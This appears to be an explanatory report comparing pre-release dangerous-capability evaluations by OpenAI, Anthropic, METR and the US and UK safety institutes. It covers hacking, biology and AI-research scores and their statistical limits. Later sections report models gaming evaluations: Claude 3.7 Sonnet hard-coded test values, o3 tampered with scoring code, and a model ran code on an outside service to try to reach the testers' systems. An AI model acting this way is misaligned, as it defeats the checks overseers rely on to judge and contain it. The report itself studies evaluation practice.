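In January 2025, OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium on autonomy, mainly because of its performance on SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 39% on that test with Agentless, the scaffold OpenAI had used for o1, and 61% with an internal scaffold that let it edit files and debug its code step by step.

If OpenAI had used only the old scaffold, o3-mini would have looked slightly worse than o1, which OpenAI had rated Low. Most of the 22-point difference probably comes from the tools, though some may come from the slightly different, non-final checkpoint that OpenAI used for the run with tools. METR had found a similar effect with o1, whose rank against Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed with the scaffold.

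OpenAI said it did not rate o3-mini High because the model did poorly on more realistic research tasks. In one of these tests, a model must reproduce changes that OpenAI engineers had made to the company's code. Both versions of o3-mini scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that the model was following instructions badly and was confused about the format for using tools. Even after repeated examples and corrections, it kept trying to call a nonexistent command-line tool instead of using Python.

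A failure of that kind is weak evidence that o3-mini could not have written the code, so it is also weak evidence that the model was below High. The other evidence was better. For example, o3-mini's medal rate in the machine-learning competitions was more than ten percentage points lower than o1-preview's. A wrong answer would also have been more serious than with o1, because OpenAI's rules did not allow the company to deploy a model that was still High after safety measures.

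OpenAI had improved its handling of checkpoints by then. It listed which version of o3-mini each test had used, and it ran most tests on the version it launched. The exceptions were the red teaming, two persuasion tests with human graders, and the SWE-bench run with tools, whose result mattered most for the new rating.

### What changed with o3?

Three months later, o3's hacking scores were far higher. With 12 attempts per challenge, o3-mini had solved 61% of the high-school challenges, 21% of the collegiate ones and 21% of the professional ones. OpenAI reported 89%, 68% and 59% for o3. It credited the gains to better use of tools and an ability to make use of long runs. The earlier models had struggled in these areas, which is further reason to think o1's low scores partly reflected a lack of skill with tools.

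OpenAI still placed o3 below the High threshold for cybersecurity because it judged the professional score insufficient and o3 had failed a new, more realistic test. In this test, an agent starts on one computer in a copy of a small online shop's network and must get through several systems to sensitive data in cloud storage, without knowing where the weaknesses are. No model managed this unaided, or even with a rough plan of the attack. When OpenAI supplied part of the solution code, o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model released with it, succeeded fairly often. On an easier network, o4-mini came close to succeeding unaided but failed at the last step. These failures are decent evidence that o3 could not yet run such an operation by itself, but they don't show how much it could help a skilled attacker who supplied the missing steps.

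The results on AI self-improvement were mixed. The helpful-only o3 solved 71% of SWE-bench Verified. o3 scored 44% on reproducing the work of OpenAI's engineers, a test that o3-mini had failed completely, and OpenAI again pointed to better instruction following and tool use. But o3 scored only 18% on reproducing published AI research from scratch, below o1's 23%. OpenAI concluded that o3 could handle well-specified coding tasks but fell well short of a competent research assistant.

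OpenAI's models came closest to the High threshold in biology. In the card for deep research, its web-browsing research agent, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross that threshold. OpenAI repeated the warning for o3 and expected its models to cross the threshold soon.

o3's web access made these tests harder to interpret, because a model that can search the web may find the answers to a published test. OpenAI therefore left out results with browsing for the hacking challenges. This prevents cheating, but a real attacker would have web access, so the scores may understate what o3 could do for one. In a test of correcting laboratory protocols, only one version of o3 beat the median human expert, and it was the helpful-only model with browsing switched on. OpenAI could not tell how much of that result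 came from ability, since people might have discussed the questions online.

OpenAI ran automated tests throughout o3's training and again on the versions it was preparing to launch. It also reported a final round of tests before o1's launch, but the scores it published came from the near-final checkpoint. A final round of automated tests can catch late changes like the ones in o1-preview if the scaffold lets the model use what it has learned.

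## What did the US and UK government institutes find in o1?

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (both then called AISI) tested a version of o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before OpenAI released the model on 5 December 2024. OpenAI mentioned the tests in the o1 system card but left out the results, which the institutes published about two weeks later. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they reported that o1 was largely on a par with models already publicly available, except that it solved some cryptography challenges the others could not.

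In their joint technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) declined to judge whether o1 was safe to release. They compared it with four reference models: o1-preview, GPT-4o, and the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the results below, "Claude" means the October version.

### How the institutes ran their tests

Each institute ran its own tests, but both followed the same five steps.

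1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and read the results, looking for problems that might be holding the model back.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the test environments to fix those problems.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. Some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks to make them rarer.
5. They ran the full set again and reviewed the results.

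Staff made the later fixes on practice tasks, which reduces the risk of tuning the agent to the test and getting a score the model couldn't repeat on other tasks. The practice tasks and the test were not perfectly separated, because staff had already seen the first full run when they made those fixes.

The agents used a simple loop, much like METR's basic scaffold, that ran one command at a time and showed the model the result. Their tools included a command line, Python and a file editor. For hacking tasks, the agent also had Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

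This early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and all their o1 results reflect these changes. They made no claims about other versions of o1, but thought a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests. METR had seen similar problems with o1 when using its own software, which suggests that the model was the main cause.

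### Hacking

The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges that Stanford researchers collected from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest challenge and almost 25 hours on the hardest. Each model had ten attempts per challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

The UK institute used 47 challenges. It had developed 32 of them privately, partly to make it less likely that models had seen them in training. Experts rated the skill level each challenge required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

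| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench, solved at least once in 10 attempts | 45% | 35% |
| US: Cybench, average per attempt | 35% | 30% |
| UK: technical non-expert level, 10 attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK: apprentice level, 10 attempts | 46% or 36% | 46% |

The last row has two figures for o1 because the technical report is inconsistent. Its summary of the hacking results gives 46%, but the detailed results and the online summary give 36%. There were only 13 apprentice-level challenges, so the difference is about one challenge. With either figure, o1 did no better than Claude.

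On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. It solved one of the three on all ten attempts, which is good evidence of an ability the other models lacked in this scaffold. It solved another only once in ten attempts, which could be luck.

o1's overall lead is less certain. It solved 18 challenges, and Claude solved 14 of those and no others. If two equally capable models differed on four challenges, one of them would solve all four one time in eight. In OpenAI's tests, o1 scored slightly below o1-preview on professional hacking challenges, while in the US institute's tests it scored ten points above. The tasks and scaffolds differed, and neither gap is large enough to show which model was better at hacking.

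In the UK tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, o1 solved only challenges that at least one reference model had also solved. Claude solved one challenge at the next level up, "practitioner", that o1 did not. On tasks that required planning and carrying out a multi-step attack, o1 completed some at the non-expert level and none above it, but the UK institute had too few suitable tasks to draw strong conclusions.

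These scores don't measure some kinds of help that would be useful to an attacker. In separate testing, the UK institute found that o1-preview could warn a user when a technique might set off security alerts and advise on how to avoid them. It expected o1 to do the same. The institute also ran no automated tests of social engineering, where an attacker tricks people into giving access, and only two of its challenges reached the expert level.

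### Why ten attempts added so little

o1 succeeded on 35% of its individual attempts at Cybench. If every attempt at every challenge had an independent 35% chance of success, the share solved at least once in ten attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.35)^10 ≈ 0.99

o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45%) at least once in ten attempts. It solved 13 on all ten attempts, five on between one and four, and 22 on none. If its failures had been spread randomly across the challenges, it would have solved nearly all of them at least once. Because the failures clustered on the same challenges, running the same agent another ten times would probably have added few new solutions.

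Clustered failures don't prove that a model lacks the ability, because a fault in the scaffold could also block it every time. Here, difficulty probably explains most of the failures. o1 solved 18 of the 24 challenges the fastest human team had solved within 75 minutes, and none of the 16 that had taken longer. The cause is less certain for the six easier challenges it never solved. Cybersecurity specialists from the institute, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the runs, but the institute did not publish a count of failures by cause, as METR did.

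On other tasks, repeated attempts helped a lot. The UK institute also used METR's task with the hostile script, in which a value has to be written to a file after the agent has stopped. o1 succeeded on 11% of attempts, but it solved 57% of the task's 28 versions at least once in ten attempts. That is not much lower than the 69% expected if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

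### Biology

Only the US institute published biology results. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and compared the models with PhD-level experts. The models had to answer every question but the experts could skip some, so the institute gave the experts the score expected from a random guess on each question they skipped.

o1 scored below the experts on four of the five categories tested: laboratory protocols, scientific figures, DNA and protein sequences, and molecular cloning, which involves multi-step procedures for joining pieces of DNA. It roughly matched them on reading data from tables.

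The experts had been allowed outside software for the sequence and cloning questions, so the institute gave the models Python with standard biology packages. With these tools, o1 improved substantially on sequences and came close to the experts. The tools made little difference on cloning, but o1 matched the experts there when the institute took o1's most common answer over 20 attempts. This is a more realistic gain than a gain in pass@k, because a user can pick the most common answer without knowing which answer is right. The cloning category has only 33 questions, so the comparison is rough.

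A model can sometimes get a multiple-choice question right by eliminating the wrong options. To test for this, the institute converted 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself. o1 and the reference models generally did worse on these. Some of the drop came from small counting errors. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for the length of a piece of DNA when the correct answer was 379.

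These questions cover ordinary research skills, so they do not directly test OpenAI's judgement that o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. The institute was unsure how the scores related to real risk and recommended studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help.

### Software and AI development

The US institute tested AI development with nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent must improve a machine-learning model's accuracy or speed. A score of 0% matches the starting point, and 100% matches the best human result or, where there was none, the highest possible score. The agent could not submit until it had used 25 messages or 30 minutes of running time. This rule reduces the effect of giving up early, which Kwa and colleagues identified as the cause of half of the failed o1 runs they read.

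o1 averaged 48% per attempt, against 49% for the best reference model. When the institute took the best of ten attempts at each task, o1 averaged 81%, ahead of o1-preview at 78% and Claude at 73%. These differences are within the margins of error. The best-of-ten scores are also slightly too high, because the institute used the same data to choose the best attempt and to score it.

The UK institute adapted just over half of its software and reasoning tasks from METR. The table gives average success per attempt on some of them.

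| Task | o1 | o1-preview | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions needing a web browser, easiest level | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| Research questions needing a web browser, hardest level | 26% | 21% | 12% |
| Working out the rule behind a hidden function | 84% | 82% | 51% |
| Building a simple web interface for a program | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Answering with tools that may be faulty | 24% | 73% | 72% |

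Across all the software engineering tasks, o1 averaged 50% and Claude 67%. On general reasoning, o1 averaged 57% and o1-preview 58%. All the models almost always failed the machine-learning tasks, where o1 and Claude each scored 2%.

In the row on faulty tools, o1 did far worse than its own early version. Its known trouble with tool calls is a likely reason, but doesn't fully explain the results, because o1 also needed tools for the research questions and led on those. The scaffold may also have put o1 at a disadvantage, because the UK institute ran its practice tasks for this part on Claude and GPT-4o, then fixed only errors serious enough to stop tasks from working.

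Repeated attempts also narrowed the gap between o1 and the other models here. On tasks that take an expert less than an hour, o1's average success rate per attempt was 55%, below o1-preview's 60% and Claude's 58%. With up to ten attempts, it reached 84%, slightly above both. That lead is too small to mean much, but o1 was evidently less consistent than the others and about as capable at its best.

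### How far could the scores be from o1's limit?

The institutes spent much less on each task than hiring a person would cost. In a hypothetical case where an expert charges $500 for a job and one attempt by the model costs $5, a user could pay for 99 more attempts, or one much longer attempt, before the model cost as much as the expert. On Cybench, more attempts of the same length would probably have added little, but longer ones might have helped, because o1 kept solving new challenges late in its 100 messages, after the other models had mostly levelled off. Later UK studies with larger token budgets found the same kind of effect.

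The published error bars do not account for this. The institutes calculated each one by dividing the standard deviation of the scores across tasks by √(N − 1), where N is the number of tasks. For o1's 45% on 40 Cybench challenges, this gives

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08

or about eight percentage points either way. This range reflects the chance that a different selection of challenges would have been easier or harder. It leaves out how much the score would change with a different scaffold, as the institutes pointed out.

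That effect can be at least as large. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how two weeks of work on the scaffold raised a leading model's score on practice hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The model and tasks were different, so the figure can't be used to correct o1's score, but it shows that a score with a narrow error bar can still understate what a model can do. UK AISI said in 2024 that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities.

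It also did not read every transcript from its software tests, so it may have counted some good work as failure because of small formatting errors. METR had judged about 70% of o1's failures on its own tasks to be spurious, but the institutes gave no such estimate for theirs.

### What the institutes have published since

In 2025, the UK institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both had early access to o3, but OpenAI's o3 system card includes none of their results. UK AISI's publications list includes a report on o1 but none on o3. A possible reason is that outside evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). They could publish independent tests of the released model.

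A month before their report on o1, the institutes published a joint report on the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The UK institute published no separate report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with extended thinking. Some of the institutes' later work with Anthropic was on safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers tried out prototypes before release.

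The December 2025 report from UK AISI combined results from more than 30 models without naming them. The best completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, compared with less than 9% in late 2023. In biology, the institute first saw models write workable laboratory protocols in late 2024. It tested o1 at that time and withheld the biology results, but it did not say in the report whether o1 was one of those models.

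In 2026, the institute again published detailed results for named models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers an Anthropic model announced that April. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

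A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished the simulation in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier checkpoint had failed. The institute concluded that estimates of a model's capabilities can change meaningfully with later versions of that model. The same caution applies to the institutes' o1 results, because they tested an early version.

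The same work tracked the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time. The institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Both succeeded almost every time on the institute's longest tasks, even with a deliberately small token budget, so those tasks were too easy to measure the models' abilities well.

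Cheating has also made high scores harder to trust. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. In one case, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute had accidentally made a test impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems.

CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). That month, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best American models, most clearly in software engineering and hacking. In July 2026, the US and UK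 institutes jointly found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also trailed the leading closed American models in hacking.

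## Did Claude score higher with extended thinking switched on?

The government institutes could compare o1 only with other models, so their results did not show how much its long reasoning contributed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed a more direct comparison because users can switch its extended thinking on and off. Anthropic published little of that comparison for its dangerous capability tests. Longer thinking raised Claude's score on one of four sets of laboratory questions, and experts who graded its answers about biological weapons often saw no benefit. Some tests had only 33 questions, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed.

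### What the switch measures

Anthropic switches extended thinking on or off with an instruction before the conversation. The trained model is the same either way, so if the scores differ by more than chance, the thinking is the cause. By contrast, when o1 scores higher than GPT-4o, the cause could be the reasoning, newer training data or anything else OpenAI changed between the two models.

The switch does not measure the effect of reasoning training. Reinforcement learning shaped the weights that Claude uses in both modes, and it may have taught the model skills that help even when it answers at once. Let U be the score the model would get without reasoning training, A the trained model's score with thinking off, and B its score with thinking on. Then

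B − U = (B − A) + (A − U)

and the switch measures only B − A. If U were 40%, A 55% and B 60% (invented figures), the switch would show a gain of five points, although reasoning training had added twenty. To measure the rest, Anthropic would have had to test a version that differed only in lacking the reasoning training, and it published no such test. METR's comparison of DeepSeek's R1 with V3 comes closer to measuring B − U, and there the time horizons were almost equal.

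A model can still reason with extended thinking switched off. It can write out some steps in its answer, and an agent can work through a problem over many commands. In the hacking tests, Anthropic's scaffold also prompted Claude to reason step by step and reflect on its progress. A small gap in scores between the modes could therefore mean that the model reasoned a good deal in both.

Testers can't switch off reasoning in OpenAI's o1 and o3. They can compare o3 at low and high reasoning effort, which shows the effect of more reasoning but not how the model would perform without any. They can also compare o3 with a different model.

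### Six versions and two modes

Anthropic tested six checkpoints of Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

- an early version with little fine-tuning,
- two helpful-only versions, which lacked the usual safety training,
- two candidates for release, and
- the final model.

Testing the early versions gave Anthropic time to adapt its tests to extended thinking before it urgently needed the results. It generally published scores for the final model, whereas OpenAI had published o1's scores from a near-final checkpoint. The main exception was a set of trials with human participants, which Anthropic did not repeat with the final model. Instead, it checked that the final model scored about the same on automated tests as the version the participants had used.

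Anthropic ran each version with extended thinking on and off "where possible", but didn't say where it was not possible. It said it used extended thinking throughout the weapons tests. That is a sensible way to look for the most a model can do, but readers also need the scores with thinking off to see what the thinking added.

The people deciding on the release saw the highest score any version had achieved on each test. They included the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Different versions did best in different areas, so the combined scores were at least as high as those of any single version.

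Taking the highest score also tends to pick out lucky runs. If twelve equally capable versions take a test, and chance moves their scores independently with a standard deviation of five points, the highest score will be about eight points above their true level on average. Overestimating capability is the safer error when the aim is to rule out a danger. But taking the highest score makes the results less useful for studying extended thinking, because that score could come from either mode.

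Thinking can also change how often a model refuses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 1.73% of simple, clearly harmful requests with thinking off and 0.35% with thinking on. Thinking might therefore lower the released model's score on weapons questions. To avoid this problem, Anthropic used helpful-only versions in its weapons tests when it had them.

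### One improvement in four

Anthropic tested Claude on four of the five categories of LAB-Bench questions that the US institute had used for o1. It gave the model no web search or biology software, and varied how long it could think. Longer thinking improved the score only on ProtocolQA, where the model has to find errors in altered laboratory protocols. It did not help with scientific figures, DNA and protein sequences, or molecular cloning.

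Extended thinking may have helped with protocols because a model can find errors by going back over the text and checking each step against the others. With figures, the difficulty may be seeing them correctly, which longer thinking doesn't improve. With sequences, the missing software may have mattered more, since o1 had improved substantially when the US institute gave it Python. But it is easy to explain a result after seeing it, and the one improvement could be luck. If thinking had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5% standard would still show at least one apparent effect about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4).

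Outside experts also graded Claude's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons by hand and compared them with answers from people with relevant PhDs. Claude did better than the people with PhDs on 17 questions. The graders remarked that thinking mode often did not seem to produce a better answer, and that the answers resembled those of the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no such mode. Anthropic did not publish separate scores with and without extended thinking.

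This would make sense if the questions mostly tested knowledge. Thinking can help a model recall facts and combine them, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. In mathematics, where the model can work out the answer from the question, Claude's accuracy had risen steadily as it thought for longer.

Anthropic gave more detail about how the two modes performed on ordinary benchmarks. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company reported results with and without thinking. For a science test and a mathematics test, Anthropic added a third result, obtained by having a learned scoring function choose the best of 256 answers.

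### How large an effect could 33 questions miss?

Suppose Anthropic had run the 33 questions once in each mode and treated the runs as independent. With about 17 correct answers in each, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be

√(2 × 0.515 × 0.485 / 33) ≈ 0.123

At the usual 5% standard, the scores must differ by about 1.96 times this amount, which is 24 percentage points or eight questions, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If Claude had answered 17 questions well with thinking off and 24 with it on, the difference could still have been luck. Yet a score of 24 is only three short of 27, the point at which Anthropic would have stopped treating the test as evidence against a dangerous level of knowledge.

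Both runs use the same questions, so an evaluator can detect a smaller difference by pairing the results and counting only the questions where the two modes differ. Suppose there are six of these, and Claude gets each one right only with thinking on. If thinking made no difference, all six would favour the same mode only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5^6), so a gain of six questions would be significant at the 5% level. The advantage of pairing shrinks as more results differ. With ten differing results, at least nine would have to favour thinking, which is a net gain of eight.

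The cloning category of LAB-Bench is just as small, so the lack of improvement there is only weak evidence against a small or moderate effect. An evaluator would need about 770 questions to reduce the margin of error from 24 points to five without pairing, which is more than experts could realistically grade by hand before each release.

These calculations don't account for disagreement between graders. In May 2025, Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 18 of 33 instead of 17 and warned that human grading made the scores unreliable. The graders' remarks are reasonable evidence against a very large benefit from extended thinking on these questions, but a moderate benefit is still possible.

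### Why Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at level 2

Anthropic based its decision on Claude's best performance, with or without extended thinking. A model reaches the level 3 threshold for weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain a weapon and use it.

The most direct test was a trial in which Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants from an outside company averaged 24% without Claude and 50% with it, and Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both groups, access to Claude multiplied the average score by about 2.1.

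Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if people with Claude scored at most 2.8 times as high as people without it, and thought a ratio of 5 or more in a real-world trial would mean significant additional risk. People without Claude scored about 24%, so the 2.8 limit corresponds to a score of about 67% with Claude. A ratio of 5 was impossible in this trial, because even a perfect score would give only about 4.2. Anthropic had also decided in advance that an average of 80% with Claude would indicate level 3.

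One employee using Claude scored 91%, well above that figure. But according to Anthropic, even the best plan made with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. This is fairly good evidence that novices using Claude did not pose a large danger at the time, although two days of planning on paper may not show what a determined group could achieve over months.

The other biology tests were less informative. On a long virology task with 13 parts, Claude scored 69.7% under the strictest approach to safety. Anthropic would have treated a score below 50% as ruling out level 3 and a score above 80% as indicating it, so this result did neither, though it was closer to the upper threshold. Claude and its predecessor both exceeded the human baseline on a separate virology test with images. Anthropic considered LAB-Bench too easy for its results to rule anything out.

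The case for level 2 therefore rested mainly on the planning trial, the knowledge questions and three days of testing by Deloitte's experts, who found critical errors in Claude's advice. Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from level 3, which seems generous given the virology score. Anthropic also cautioned that its next model had a substantial probability of needing level 3 safeguards.

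The results on autonomous work were clearer. Anthropic tested Claude on 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified that Anthropic expected would take a person more than an hour. Claude solved an average of 9.65, or 23%, below the threshold of 50%. On METR's task of removing near-duplicates from a collection of text, 4 of 30 runs (13%) reached the required accuracy, below Anthropic's threshold of 20%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed in 4 or fewer of 30 runs about a quarter of the time, so this result was weak evidence that Claude was below the threshold.

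Anthropic did not compare Claude's scores with and without extended thinking in its published results for hacking or software tasks, where extended thinking might have helped more because the runs were long. In the hacking tests, Claude solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, compared with 11 and 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also stole all the target data in two of three simulated networks, with the help of software that handled the low-level steps. Anthropic did not treat this result as a sign of immediate harm, because the software did not yet work outside those scenarios.

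### METR's evaluation

METR published its evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025, more than a month after the model's release. METR's *Evaluation reports* notes that METR worked in partnership with Anthropic but takes no payment for such evaluations.

In a short summary, METR called the work preliminary and reported no significant evidence of a dangerous level of autonomous ability. But it found Claude impressive on some of the AI research tasks in its RE-Bench suite, those where the agent can see how well its work is really performing. With reliable feedback, an agent can try many changes and keep those that help. This is possible in some real research, such as making a program run faster, but in other research it takes weeks to find out whether an idea was good.

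Anthropic had reported much weaker results than METR on its own version of four RE-Bench tasks. Claude averaged 0.24, on a scale where an expert's solution scores 1, and any improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was within the noise. Anthropic warned against comparing these scores with METR's because the two ran the tasks on different infrastructure. The choice of tasks may also explain some of the difference.

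Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much a score can depend on when the tester takes it. Claude had to speed up a program that trains a small language model. An expert had made it four times as fast. Claude measured the program, found the slow parts, tested its changes one by one and reached a sevenfold speedup with every check passing. It then tried further changes, which broke some checks, and wrote the expected values into the code so that the checks would pass. The program ended up slower than at the start. Anthropic recorded the best speedup during each run, so the score captured what Claude had achieved before it cheated, whereas scoring only the final program would have recorded a failure.

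Newer models have surpassed these results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page scores each of METR's published runs as a success or failure, and lists success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why Claude Opus 4 received level 3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, as it had expected to do for its next model. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with level 2 safeguards. The table compares Opus 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

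| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Result needed to rule out the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score with Claude divided by score without | 2.1 (1.53 under a newer rubric) | 2.53 | 2.8 or less |
| Long virology tasks | 69.7% | 83% and 72% | Below 50% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 (later 18) | 17 of 33 | Below 27 |
| Software problems taking over an hour | 9.65 of 42 | 16.6 of 42 | 21 or less |
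| Removing near-duplicates, successful runs | 13% | 33% | Below 20% |

The virology task scores are not strictly comparable because Anthropic had one such task in February and two in May, and it gave Opus 4 up to five attempts.

In the planning trial, Opus 4 was under the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out level 3. The trial's small size supports that judgement. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and scores averaged 25% ± 13% without Claude and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4. If these margins are the standard deviations among individuals and each group had nine people, a 95% range for the ratio of the two averages runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, well past the limit.

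The grading adds more uncertainty. When Deloitte updated its rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.53, but the limit stayed at 2.8. If Opus 4's ratio had differed between rubrics in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5 under the old one, over the limit. Nobody knows whether the ratios would scale like this.

Outside experts also saw substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, and several thought Opus 4 behaved in a fundamentally different way from any model they had tested. But Opus 4 showed no progress on the knowledge questions, and every participant in the planning trial still made critical mistakes. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had reached the level 3 threshold, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule that out. Anthropic thought it could rule it out for Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70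 and smaller gains elsewhere.

Extended thinking may have contributed to Opus 4's results, but the published figures do not show how much. Anthropic again ran tests with and without it "where possible" and used it in most of the biology tests. Participants in the planning trial could use extended thinking and Claude's research tools as they liked, so the trial measured the combined effect of the model, extended thinking and the tools.

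### From a switch to a range of settings

Comparing thinking on with thinking off soon became less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) introduced an "effort" setting, which affects how many tokens the model uses for everything, including thinking, tool calls and the final answer. Anthropic still compared the two thinking modes, but only for the best-performing checkpoints. It ran every LAB-Bench category with thinking on and published no scores with thinking off.

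By February 2026, Claude could also set its own thinking time for a task, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 calls adaptive thinking. Anthropic ran its general capability tests at the maximum effort setting, but that setting did not always give the highest score.

| Model and test | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 60.4% | 58.3% |
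| Opus 4.6, abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Opus 4.6, tasks using many tools (MCP-Atlas) | 62.7% | 59.5% |

These gaps are small and could be due to chance, and none of the tests measures a dangerous ability. Still, an evaluator who wants a model's best score can't assume that the maximum setting will produce it.

Effort can matter far more on hard programming tasks. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that scores on the hardest part of the FrontierCode benchmark rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored around 5–6% at every setting. The benefit evidently depends on the model as well as the task, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's nearly flat biology results are a poor guide to other tests or later models.

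Older tests also needed changes to support thinking and effort settings. Anthropic updated the image-based virology test, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives scores from both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful. Both models scored far above the human expert average of 22.1%, so the change did not affect which safeguards they needed.

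A few points on a biology test now rarely affect that decision, because Anthropic assumes that its new models can significantly help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it applies safeguards to match. By October 2026, it was treating even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, this way (Anthropic, 2026). It is harder to tell whether its strongest models could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied heavily on experts working with the model, usually with extended thinking on, and concluded with some uncertainty that it could not replace such specialists.

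## How did cheating by o3 affect METR's measurements?

In the tests of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main concern was that scores were too low. With o3, scores could also be too high, because the model sometimes tampered with the scoring code instead of doing the task. METR counted those runs as failures. This hardly affected the results on its main set of tasks, because METR caught o3 cheating in fewer than 1% of those runs. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in about 30% of runs. By June 2026, whether cheating runs counted as failures could change a newer model's estimated time horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270.

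### A record on one suite and a weak result on the other

Before OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025, METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models on two task suites. HCAST consists mainly of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, many of which an agent either passes or fails. In RE-Bench, the AI research suite that METR had also used for o1-preview, the agent has to improve something measurable, such as the speed of a program.

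According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, o3 had a time horizon of about 90 minutes and o4-mini about 75 minutes. Both did better than any other public model METR had tested and better than METR had projected from earlier trends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 54 minutes. METR had updated its tasks, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 39 minutes that Kwa and colleagues gave for o1.

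o3 also had a bigger budget than Claude. It could use up to 16 million tokens in an HCAST run, against 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A METR staff member doubted that more tokens would have helped Claude much, because earlier agents had stopped improving well before they reached the limit, but admitted that the limit might be out of date. The scaffolds were basic. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR is quoted as saying that it used only "simple agent scaffolds" and expected more elicitation to raise the scores. Since o1 had overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet only after METR adapted its scaffold, o3's hour and a half could also be well short of what the model could do.

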